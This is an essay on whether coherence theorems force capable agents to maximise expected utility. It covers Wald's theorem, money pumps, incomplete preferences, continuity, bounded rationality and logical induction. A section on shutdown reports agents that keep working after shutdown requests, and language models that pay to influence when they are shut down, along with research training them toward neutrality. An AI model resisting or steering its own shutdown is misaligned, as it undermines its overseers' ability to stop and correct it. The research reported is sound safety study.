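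Yudkowsky predicts that people will be unable to say in advance where such an agent will make a large error of this kind. If we can foresee a violation, the agent should be able to find it too, and should already have removed it if it matters. So we may as well treat the agent as coherent.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what an agent could work out to what it has worked out. Cherniak's man at the petrol tank already knew everything he needed to see his mistake, and a bystander could have predicted the explosion. Yudkowsky could reply that a sufficiently optimised agent would not have such lapses. But if any agent with a predictable lapse counts as insufficiently optimised, the claim is true by definition and no longer predicts anything. To test the claim, we would need a measure of optimisation that does not depend on coherence.

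The Arbital essay lists several ways its prediction could fail. Some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm, so removing them is not worth even a tiny amount of computation. A training method might produce a very capable agent and still reliably fail to remove one kind of incoherence, though the incoherence would persist only if the agent also tolerated it when examining itself. People might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevent it from modifying itself. There might even be something better than probability theory that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky concludes that a plan for building AI safely should not depend on the system becoming coherent unless the plan has other safeguards.

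### What the complete class theorem adds

The losses so far come from a handful of examples. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, though he admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied how to make decisions from data without knowing the true state of the world. He considered the class of procedures that minimise expected loss for some assignment of prior probabilities. He proved that, under what he called "weak conditions", for any procedure outside this class, some procedure inside it does at least as well whatever the true state is.

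In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski gives an example with two possible worlds and three options. Option X is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, option Y is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second, and the safe option, Z, is worth 2 in both. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, since each is worth less than Z in one of the worlds. But tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y has an expected value of 5.5 in both worlds, so the coin toss dominates Z.

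No credences would make Z the best choice either. If the first world has probability p, the expected utility of X is 10 − 9p and that of Y is 1 + 9p. These add up to 11, so at least one is always 5.5 or more, while Z is worth only 2.

We can see why this holds more generally by plotting each option as a point whose coordinates are its values in the two worlds. Choosing between options by tossing coins with different odds fills in the space between the points and makes a solid shape. The undominated choices lie along the shape's upper right edge. Through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the odds on the two worlds at which that choice maximises expected utility. Conversely, an agent that gives every world some chance and maximises expected utility cannot be following a dominated policy, because a policy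 that did better in one world and no worse in the others would have a higher expected utility.

If there are infinitely many options, the first half of this may require assigning some worlds zero probability. A commenter on Demski's post gives the example of a forecaster who always gives a coin a 0% chance of landing heads and loses points according to the square of her error. No other policy does as well if the coin lands tails, so hers is undominated. But it is the best policy only for someone certain of tails.

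Demski prefers Wald's theorem mainly because it requires no trader or series of bets. He thinks money pumps and Dutch books show what would happen to an agent in certain hypothetical games, but that an agent should be judged by how well it does in the decisions it actually faces. Wald's theorem also derives probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took as given.

The theorem does not derive utilities, however. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states it for an agent that starts with a set of possible worlds and a numerical utility for each outcome. An agent with circular preferences has no such numbers, so the theorem does not apply to it. The coin toss argument also assumes that gambles are judged by their average value, since it counts an even chance of 1 or 10 as better than a certain 2. Demski sketches a way around this that treats the result of the toss as part of the world. But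 in half of the resulting worlds the toss yields 1 and Z yields 2, so the toss no longer dominates Z, and the argument needs further axioms.

The theorem also does not require an agent to act on its own credences. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is in the second world but picks Y. Given those credences, Y has an expected utility of 1.09, compared with 9.91 for X. Y is still undominated, because no option does better in the first world. The theorem shows only that Y would be the right choice for an agent with some other credences.

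Even an agent that knows its policy is dominated may not know which policy to switch to. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns that an undominated rule need not dominate the rule one is currently using. For example, an agent that gave up Z for X would do worse in the first world. Sometimes people know of a better rule and still don't switch. Statisticians often use maximum likelihood, which estimates an unknown quantity by choosing the value that would make the data most probable. Charles Stein caused consternation by producing an estimator that dominates it in some problems, if losses are measured by squared error. Rougier notes that maximum likelihood is still the main method in large areas of statistics.

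### Grace's weaker claim

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, defends a more modest version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She treats the possible losses as incentives, which give an agent with something like preferences a reason to become more coherent. The agent may still have stronger reasons to do other things, or be unable to change. This version requires only that some inconsistencies make the agent lose things it wants. It does not need a theorem that every violation of the axioms leads to a loss, and Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* denies that anyone has proved one.

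AI Impacts describes roughly what must be true for an agent to respond to the incentive by changing itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences. The likely loss must be large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of that loss must motivate it to become coherent. People with power over the agent, such as its makers, could change it instead if they met similar conditions.

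The condition about motivation is not trivial. The agent that went around the circle once and lost three cents would rather have C and 100 cents than C and 97 cents, so it can regard the trip as a waste. But it also regarded every swap as an improvement worth paying for, so it could conclude that losing three cents was fine. Its preferences support both conclusions, and the argument works only if the agent gives more weight to the first. In practice people usually do, and Grace guesses that other incoherent creatures would too, but she says it isn't clear that they should by their own standards.

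She also argues that an agent can be under this pressure even if its behaviour looks fine from outside. Her example is an assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays a dollar more than it first offered and has given up the morning classes. It might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals, but if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to be small. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire a strange new goal.

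The strength of the pressure is unknown, and according to the page it may often be too weak to matter. Grace points out that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't think this shows much about machines, because computers have quickly done other things that took evolution a very long time, and because hypocrisy may have helped our ancestors get along.

### Where the pressure could come from

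Market competition acts mainly on expensive mistakes that come up often. A trader will look for an agent's circular preferences only if the expected profit exceeds the cost of looking, and a firm that loses three cents a day to such a trader will survive if it earns a few dollars more than its rivals. Competition can also remove missed gains like Robert's, since a rival that spends its money better will grow faster. But it does nothing about inconsistencies that don't affect who wins.

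Training acts on whatever affects the score in the situations it includes. According to *Agency and Coherence*, a system that learns by repeated small adjustments to its predictions is under some pressure to become coherent, though less than if other agents were trying to exploit it. The essay adds that even this weaker pressure adds up with enough training. That is plausible for conflicts that keep lowering the score, but two preferences that never come up together during training can stay in conflict however long it continues.

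The preferences of an AI's makers complicate this further. Grace imagines an AI that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Caring what day it is is not incoherent, so the AI has no reason of its own to change. Its owner, however, values red balls the same every day and so has a good reason to change it. Much of the apparent pressure toward coherence in commercial systems may therefore be pressure to want what the customer wants.

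Self-modification could correct many more flaws, since a system may look for ones that have never caused it a loss. But the search uses resources, and the consistency problem that Cherniak's imaginary computer could not solve shows how much computation a complete search can require. Omohundro also gives a reason for caution, which is that a faulty change could permanently damage the system's goals. It would be foolish to risk that to save a few cents a year. A self-modifying system should therefore fix serious flaws and any others that are easy and safe to fix, and may leave the rest.

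Reflection is the only one of these sources that might remove an inconsistency simply because it is inconsistent. An agent could learn about money pumps, as people have, and decide on principle to make its preferences consistent. But it can reflect only on conflicts it notices, and it may examine a conflict and still keep it, as some of Allais's gamblers do.

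## The view that no theorem forces capable agents to be coherent

*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no one has proved that every agent either acts as if it maximised expected utility or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Writers on AI had cited a string of theorems for this claim for more than a decade. Thornley checked what each theorem proves and did not find the claim in any of them. He accepts the weaker claim that inconsistent agents can lose things they want.

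### What the cited theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are representation theorems, and neither involves trades, losses or dominated strategies. An agent that breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is not an expected utility maximiser, but neither theorem shows that it will do badly.

Dutch book results do concern sure losses, but they apply only to credences. An agent's credences could obey every law of probability while it preferred fish to stew, stew to an omelette and an omelette to fish. No utility function fits those preferences, even though a bookmaker could not make a Dutch book against the agent's credences. Wald's complete class theorem, which is about dominated policies, comes closest to what the argument needs, but it takes the agent's utilities as given.

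Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so treated an agent without circular preferences as if it had ranked all its options. An agent may lack circular preferences simply because it has few preferences.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems about what agents will do. They depend on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers, and Thornley thinks one of those assumptions is probably false.

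### A swap that leaves the agent worse off

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as it would with one of two equal pots of money. But she may well still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

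She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. If she starts with the egg and the dollar, she may swap them for the album, and may then swap the album for the egg alone. She would then have something she likes less than what she started with. However, she would not have preferred what she got in each swap to what she gave up, as she would have with circular preferences, so she could have refused one or both swaps without acting against her preferences.

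Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option if they prefer one they have already turned down. She turned down A+ when she swapped it for B, so this rule forbids her to take A, and she keeps the album.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. The agent could have foreseen that turning down X would leave it with something worse, so it would not have turned X down.

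Real agents often don't know what offers are coming. A woman might turn down one job for another that she considers neither better nor worse, and then the second firm might go bankrupt before she starts. If every remaining job is worse than the one she refused, the rule, read literally, forbids her to take any of them. She should ignore it and take the best one left. The rule therefore needs exceptions, but this is not an argument for completeness, because someone with complete preferences could have had the same bad luck.

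### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that the two swaps do not force anyone to lose. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he builds a longer series of offers that he thinks does. Suppose an agent has an apple and has no preference between apples and oranges, even if one of them costs a cent or two. A trader makes up to four offers, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one:

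1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the apple and pays nothing.

Gustafsson reasons backward from the last offer, which the agent might accept because it has no preference between the apple and an orange that costs a cent. If the agent refuses the third offer, it could therefore end up paying for an orange it could have had for free, and it could not end up with anything it prefers to the free orange. So a cautious agent accepts the third offer.

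At the second offer, the agent is then really choosing between the apple minus two cents and the orange, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it two cents. It expects never to end up with the free apple, and it does not prefer the orange to the apple minus one cent, so refusing has no advantage, and the agent pays a cent to keep an apple it already had.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. One is that if a gap remains when the apple is made slightly worse, it also remains when the orange is made slightly worse. Another is that whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent goes on to choose. The most important one here, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up.

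Thornley's rule takes those rejected options into account. By the fourth offer, the agent has refused a free orange, so it will not pay a cent for one. This removes the risk that Gustafsson's reasoning started from, and the agent can refuse every offer and keep its apple. The rule does not cover the first offer, because the agent has not turned anything down yet, but an agent that can see a way to keep the apple for free has no reason to pay for it.

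Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this would block his money pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality does. He argues that once the free orange is gone, having refused it is like a sunk cost, and it is hard to see why taking the other orange would be irrational.

He may be right about that, but people who want to predict what AI will do need to know whether an agent will follow Thornley's rule, and it can do so without being rationally obliged to. The rule saves the agent money and, when the agent knows what is coming, never requires it to act against a preference. Training that penalised these losses could produce an agent that follows the rule, just as it could produce one that has filled the gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson himself says he is defending money pumps as arguments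 about rationality, not as effective ways to exploit people.

Without completeness, he can still argue against circular preferences and for a weak form of independence, but his arguments for full transitivity, stronger forms of independence and continuity all assume completeness. One of his examples shows how transitivity can fail without circular preferences. Someone who cares only about the taste of her coffee prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but she is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three, because she cannot taste the difference.

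### Replies to Thornley

Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser usage, on which a coherence theorem is one that links some way of not "shooting yourself in the foot" to some kind of consistency. Another offered a short proof that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepts the proof, but points out that an agent without circular preferences may still be far from maximising expected utility. He says that on any definition, either the theorem does not exist or it does not support the conclusion people want to draw from it. The critics have a point about his title, since most people would call von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem, but they have not shown that the argument he was attacking works.

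Other critics say that an agent following Thornley's rule acts as if its preferences were complete. After the owner swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses the plain egg, just as she would if she ranked the album above it. If decision theory is only about behaviour, it shouldn't matter that she privately has no preference.

This is right about any one series of trades, but not about her behaviour across different series. If she starts with the album and has turned nothing down, she may swap it for the plain egg. If she starts with the egg and the dollar, she may swap them for the album. A fixed ranking that allowed both swaps would put the plain egg at least as high as the album, and the album at least as high as the egg plus a dollar, so it would put the plain egg at least as high as the egg plus a dollar. But she always prefers to have the dollar too, so to predict what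 she will do, we need to know what she has turned down. We could keep a fixed ranking by counting "the egg, after refusing the egg and a dollar" as a different outcome from "the egg", but with enough distinctions like this, some ranking would fit any behaviour.

A better reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences would gain by filling them. Suppose an agent values both vaccinating children and planting trees, but has no view about how many trees are worth a vaccination. On Monday it can fund 10 vaccinations or 100 trees, and it picks the trees. On Tuesday it can fund 10 vaccinations or 200 trees, and it picks the vaccinations. Over the two days it funds 10 vaccinations and 100 trees, when it could have funded 10 vaccinations and 200 trees. An agent with a fixed exchange rate would avoid this mistake even if it didn't know Tuesday's options on Monday, because if it values 100 trees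 at least as much as 10 vaccinations, it values 200 trees more than 10 vaccinations.

An agent with a gap can also avoid the mistake if it remembers its earlier choices and applies Thornley's rule to the overall result. On Tuesday it would see that picking the vaccinations leads to a worse overall result than one it passed up, so it would pick the trees. But each such choice narrows the range of exchange rates that fit its past choices. After thousands of similar choices, it would act almost as if it had settled on a single rate.

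This reply therefore partly succeeds. An agent that makes many similar choices and cares about the total is under pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences, or to act as if it had. The pressure is much weaker for choices that come up once, such as the one between the egg and the album. It also depends on how the agent values combinations of outcomes, so the reply does not provide a theorem that forces capable agents to be coherent.

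### Why violating continuity brings no sure loss

The philosopher Adam Bales argues in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* that even an agent with no gaps could avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility. As Harris explains in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Bales rejects three claims: that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation (exploitability), that advanced AI will avoid exploitation (avoidance), and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour (informativeness).

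Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds against agents described this way. He objects instead to the exploitability argument for continuity. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who violates continuity by preferring two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refusing any risk of death for the chance of a second bar.

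Suppose she also prefers two bars minus a penny to one bar. She must then prefer two bars minus a penny to any gamble between two bars and death. If she faces a 10% chance of death and will otherwise get two bars, she will pay a penny to remove the risk. She would pay the same penny to remove a 1% risk, a one-in-a-trillion risk, or any smaller risk.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitability. She gets something she wants for her penny, so this is not a money pump. Paying to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death will almost certainly waste the penny, but there is a tiny chance that it will save her life.

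Gustafsson likewise says that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument. He describes a way of choosing that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and never leads to a sure loss. The agent picks the gamble with the lower chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only if those chances are equal. This example refutes the claim that every violation of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss.

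Violating continuity can still be a disadvantage. Almost everything a person does slightly changes her chance of dying, so someone who always put minimizing that chance ahead of getting candy would hardly ever act on her taste for candy. That might be a good reason for a designer to avoid such preferences. But Bales points out that an AI might reasonably care infinitely more about some outcomes, such as the suffering of infinitely many people, than about others. A swindler could offer it an infinite benefit for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

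### Why competent agents may remain exploitable

Bales uses a company board with three members to show that successful organisations can be exploitable. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, from best to worst. Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular, because majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, presumably because this seldom does them much harm or has benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards can also decline to reopen questions they have settled, which would protect them much as Thornley's rule protects an agent with gaps. A board is not a single mind, so the example shows only that competition can leave an exploitable pattern in place.

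Bales thinks removing such patterns helps less than people assume. An AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral loses nothing from them unless it meets someone who knows about them, wants to exploit them and has some of the mineral to trade. Anyone that determined could probably find another way to take advantage of the AI. Investors make money from less informed people by knowing more about the market, and perfectly consistent preferences would not protect those people. Developers with a limited budget might therefore do better to teach the AI about finance than to search for cycles in its preferences.

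An agent may also have a reason not to remove incoherence from its own preferences, or from those of a successor it builds. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could break the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But that successor would pay to trade C for A, which the original agent considers worse than C.

Bales accepts that optimisation will probably make AI systems less exploitable, especially in situations that come up often or in which exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's view that inconsistency gives agents an incentive to change, and weaker than the claim that AI systems will satisfy every axiom. Bales also rejects informativeness, because any behaviour fits some utility function, so we would need to know something about what an AI values before we could predict what it will do.

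### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Developers need to be able to switch AI agents off, and Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to make this possible. Current agents do not always cooperate. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work to test whether they stop. It covers seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and analyses the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first.

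Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a theorem of Thornley's about when agents interfere with shutdown. Under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. A developer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, but a slight improvement to either outcome would break the indifference, whereas a preferential gap can survive such improvements.

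Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, suppose an agent that collects coins may run for two steps or five. If it runs for two steps, it prefers one coin to none, and if it runs for five, it prefers three coins to two. But it has no preference between any two-step run and any five-step run. So it has a reason to work well however long it runs, and no reason to give up coins to make its run longer or shorter.

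An agent with complete preferences could not be like this. It would have to be indifferent between one coin in two steps and three coins in five, and also between no coins in two steps and three coins in five. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between one coin and no coins in two steps, and would have no reason to collect the coin.

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. They test whether it is useful, meaning that it collects a large share of the coins available in whatever time it runs, and whether it is neutral, meaning that it chooses randomly between lengths. The formula for neutrality is:

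Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L) × log₂ Pr(L)

Here Pr(L) is the probability that the agent's run has length L. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer length 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Simple agents moving around a grid learned to be both useful and neutral.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models and tested them in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. They report that, after training, the average probability of a model doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and almost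 none for Llama.

The LessWrong version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four language models. Models trained with the paper's method influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when they had little to gain by it. These results are encouraging for an early test, but an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths would never give anything up to change the length, and Qwen still had a 30% chance of doing so.

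Thorstad thinks the proposal reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run were worth 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. It would still get a perfect usefulness score, because that score depends only on how many coins it collects relative to what it could have collected in a run of the same length.

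Thorstad suggests that agents could instead learn to respect what people ask of them. His dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. This would be easier if it worked reliably, but it relies on the agent caring about the request. Thornley's approach is meant to work even if developers fail to give the agent the values they intended.

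*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI's preferences must violate continuity as well as completeness. An AI whose preferences violate continuity could, for example, rank obeying a shutdown command above any amount of success at its task.

The loss of performance that Thorstad describes also threatens Thornley's plan, because it gives developers a reason to remove the gap through further training. If they later reward an agent only for the number of coins it collects, the agent will do better by preferring the longer run, and that preference gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

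## The view that consistency is worth only what it gains

Bales's company board can keep its circular preferences because a new way of voting might cost more than those preferences ever do. Some philosophers and psychologists reason this way about incoherence in general. They think an agent with limited time and computing power should remove an inconsistency only if the benefit outweighs the resources used to remove it. A very intelligent agent might then knowingly keep many inconsistencies. This view is easier to accept for choices than for beliefs, because it seems that beliefs should fit the evidence whether or not they benefit the agent.

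### Evidence about things nobody cares about

Instrumentalists about epistemic rationality think that following the evidence is a means to something people want, usually true beliefs. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of how people should form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking" and compared it to engineering. You have a reason to follow an engineer's advice on building a bridge only if you want a bridge. On this account, someone who doesn't want the truth about a subject likewise has no reason to follow the evidence about it.

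The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that this view gets ordinary cases wrong. Most people don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed and would gain nothing by knowing. But someone who comes across strong evidence that he was left-handed has a reason to believe it, and she would make a mistake by concluding that he was right-handed. A true belief can even frustrate a goal. Someone about to see a film may not want to know how it ends, but if a friend blurts out the ending, she has good reason to believe him. Kelly concludes that epistemic rationality is not a kind of instrumental rationality.

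Instrumentalists can reply that people have a general goal of believing what is true, which covers even beliefs about Russell's hands. Kelly doubts that people have such a broad goal, and the filmgoer doesn't want every truth. Instrumentalists can also reply that the relevant goals belong to communities, whose members need to rely on one another's beliefs. This reply handles the Russell case better, since somebody may want to know about him one day. But an agent that does not share the community's goals may have no motive to act on reasons based on them.

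Kelly seems to be right about what people have reason to believe. If so, an agent can pursue its goals well and still be epistemically irrational about anything that doesn't affect them. A machine that predicts share prices very well could hold absurd and contradictory opinions about Russell, and neither competition nor training on share prices would correct those opinions.

### Reasonable inconsistency

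Sometimes the evidence supports inconsistent beliefs, as it does for an author who expects errors in her own book. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes a mathematician who thanked his colleagues for their help and added that they were not to blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". He may mean this sincerely. If readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he has good reason to believe that this one contains some too.

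Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so the author must change something. But an improvement is hard to find. Suppose the book again makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. If the author stopped believing that the book contains errors, he would lose a belief that is very probably true, and he would have less reason to look for errors before the second edition. If he instead gave up all 300 claims, he would lose about 297 true beliefs to get rid of about three false ones.

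He could also give up only the last claim. His remaining beliefs would be consistent, but they would imply that the last claim is false, because he would still believe that the other 299 claims are true and that something in the book is false. If he accepted that implication, he would reject a claim that is 99% likely to be true. Using credences instead would remove the conflict, but he would have to keep track of 300 probabilities and how they combine.

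Derek Parfit adapted a more extreme case from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber orders a man to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to kill his children one by one if he refuses. If the man opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can describe his car to the police. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says he is in agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber has little to gain by staying.

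Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if people acquire a disposition because they reasonably believe it will make their lives go better, it is rational for them to act on it. Parfit (2001) replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He seems to be right, since the man's excellent reason for taking the drug doesn't make it sensible for him to ask someone to kill his children.

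Deliberate irrationality helps here because the robber's threats work only on people who respond to them sensibly. A time lock that nobody could open before morning would have protected the gold just as well, without requiring the man to become irrational. A more capable agent will often have a similar safeguard available, so cases of this kind give little reason to expect it to be incoherent for long.

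### The price of a check

Everyday inconsistencies are more often a matter of saving effort. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for an account of choice suited to agents with limited information and computing capacity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop this idea by treating human thought as the best use of limited computational resources. Of all the rules that an agent's brain or hardware can run, the resource-rational one has the highest net value:

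Net value = expected benefit of the resulting choices − expected cost of the computation

A rule that makes mistakes can therefore be better than one that makes none. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades using a quick rule that produces an inconsistent choice 2% of the time. If each inconsistent choice loses 1 unit, the agent loses about 20 units. A consistency check would prevent these losses but cost 0.05 units per trade, or 50 units in total, so the agent is about 30 units better off without it. Checking every trade would be worthwhile if the rule failed more than 5% of the time, if each failure lost more than 2.5 units, or if each check cost less than 0.02 units.

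An adversary can reverse the result by choosing which trades to offer. Suppose a share *a* of the trades come from someone who has studied the quick rule and offers only trades on which it fails. The average loss per trade is then:

0.02 × (1 − *a*) + 1 × *a*

This exceeds 0.05 when *a* is above about 3.1%, so checking every trade is worthwhile once about 31 in 1,000 are hostile. An agent that can identify the adversary does even better by checking only the adversary's offers. The table gives each policy's total cost, in units, over 1,000 trades.

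| Hostile trades | Never check | Always check | Check only hostile trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 31 | 50.4 | 50 | 20.9 |
| 100 | 118 | 50 | 23 |

People can also become more consistent when someone exploits them. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviews experiments on preference reversals, in which someone chooses lottery A over lottery B but puts a higher price on B. Suppose she prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less. When researchers in one experiment exploited people this way, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another experiment, reversals were just as common afterwards, but each one cost 39% less on average. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 1,036 articles that Arkes and colleagues found had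 tested whether reversals cost people anything.

Deciding when to check also takes computation, so even a resource-rational agent will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think for too long.

### Whether coherent beliefs are more accurate

An agent that wants accurate beliefs might have a reason to be coherent even if nobody exploits it. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. One way to measure its inaccuracy is to square the distance of each credence from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add the results. Whether or not it rains, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the coherent credences are more accurate in both cases. Philosophers have proved that, on a range of such measures, moving any incoherent set of credences toward the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate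 in every possible case.

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* accepts these results but points out that they cover only finished credences, not the thinking that produced them. An agent that spends time making its credences fit together may have less time to look for evidence. Suppose one agent reads a forecast that is right nine times out of ten and predicts rain. It adopts a credence of 0.9 in rain and, carelessly, 0.15 in no rain. Its inaccuracy is about 0.03 if it rains and 1.53 if it doesn't, which averages about 0.18. Another agent skips the forecast and makes sure that its credences are coherent, at exactly 0.5 each, but its inaccuracy is 0.50.

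Coherence can also lead to worse decisions. The paper describes a buyer who chooses the safer of two cars if their prices are within $1,000 of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise. The first car costs $19,000 and has a safety rating of four stars, the second costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and the third costs $17,800 and has one. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because they are safer, but she prefers the third to the first because it is $1,200 cheaper. She could avoid these circular preferences by always buying the cheapest car, but that would be a silly way to choose.

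She could also give each car a score that combines price and safety, which would be both consistent and sensible. The paper replies that agents with limited resources often cannot consider all the relevant information. This is a good reply for a person with an afternoon to compare dozens of features, but a weak one for a machine that can score thousands of cars in a second.

### Logical induction

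Even a very fast machine could not remove every inconsistency in its credences. The laws of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including those it has had no time to work out. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who knows the digit can make a Dutch book against any agent that is less sure.

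Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a weaker standard for reasoners that have not finished thinking. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner tries to anticipate what the prover will prove or refute.
2. The reasoner posts a price for each statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a credence of 0.5. Anyone may buy or sell shares at the posted price.
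3. The traders are computer programs that look at each day's prices and decide what to buy and sell. The standard considers only fairly fast traders, whose running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values, depending on which statements turn out to be true, given what the prover has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not.

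Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if none of these traders can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their program simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and every day looks for prices at which the traders together could gain almost nothing. Those prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

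To see why this leads to coherence, suppose the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, and its profits would grow without limit, so the price must settle down. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) sketch this argument in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the prices of a statement and its negation each settled at 60 cents, a trader could make a Dutch book against the reasoner every day forever, gaining 20 cents each time. So the two prices must end up adding to $1.

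But suppose the prices add up to $1.20 for the first million days and to $1 after that. The trader gains $200,000 and then nothing more. Its profit is large but limited, so the criterion allows it. The reasoner could post nonsense on any finite number of days and still satisfy the criterion. The theory therefore guarantees coherence only in the limit, not by any particular date.

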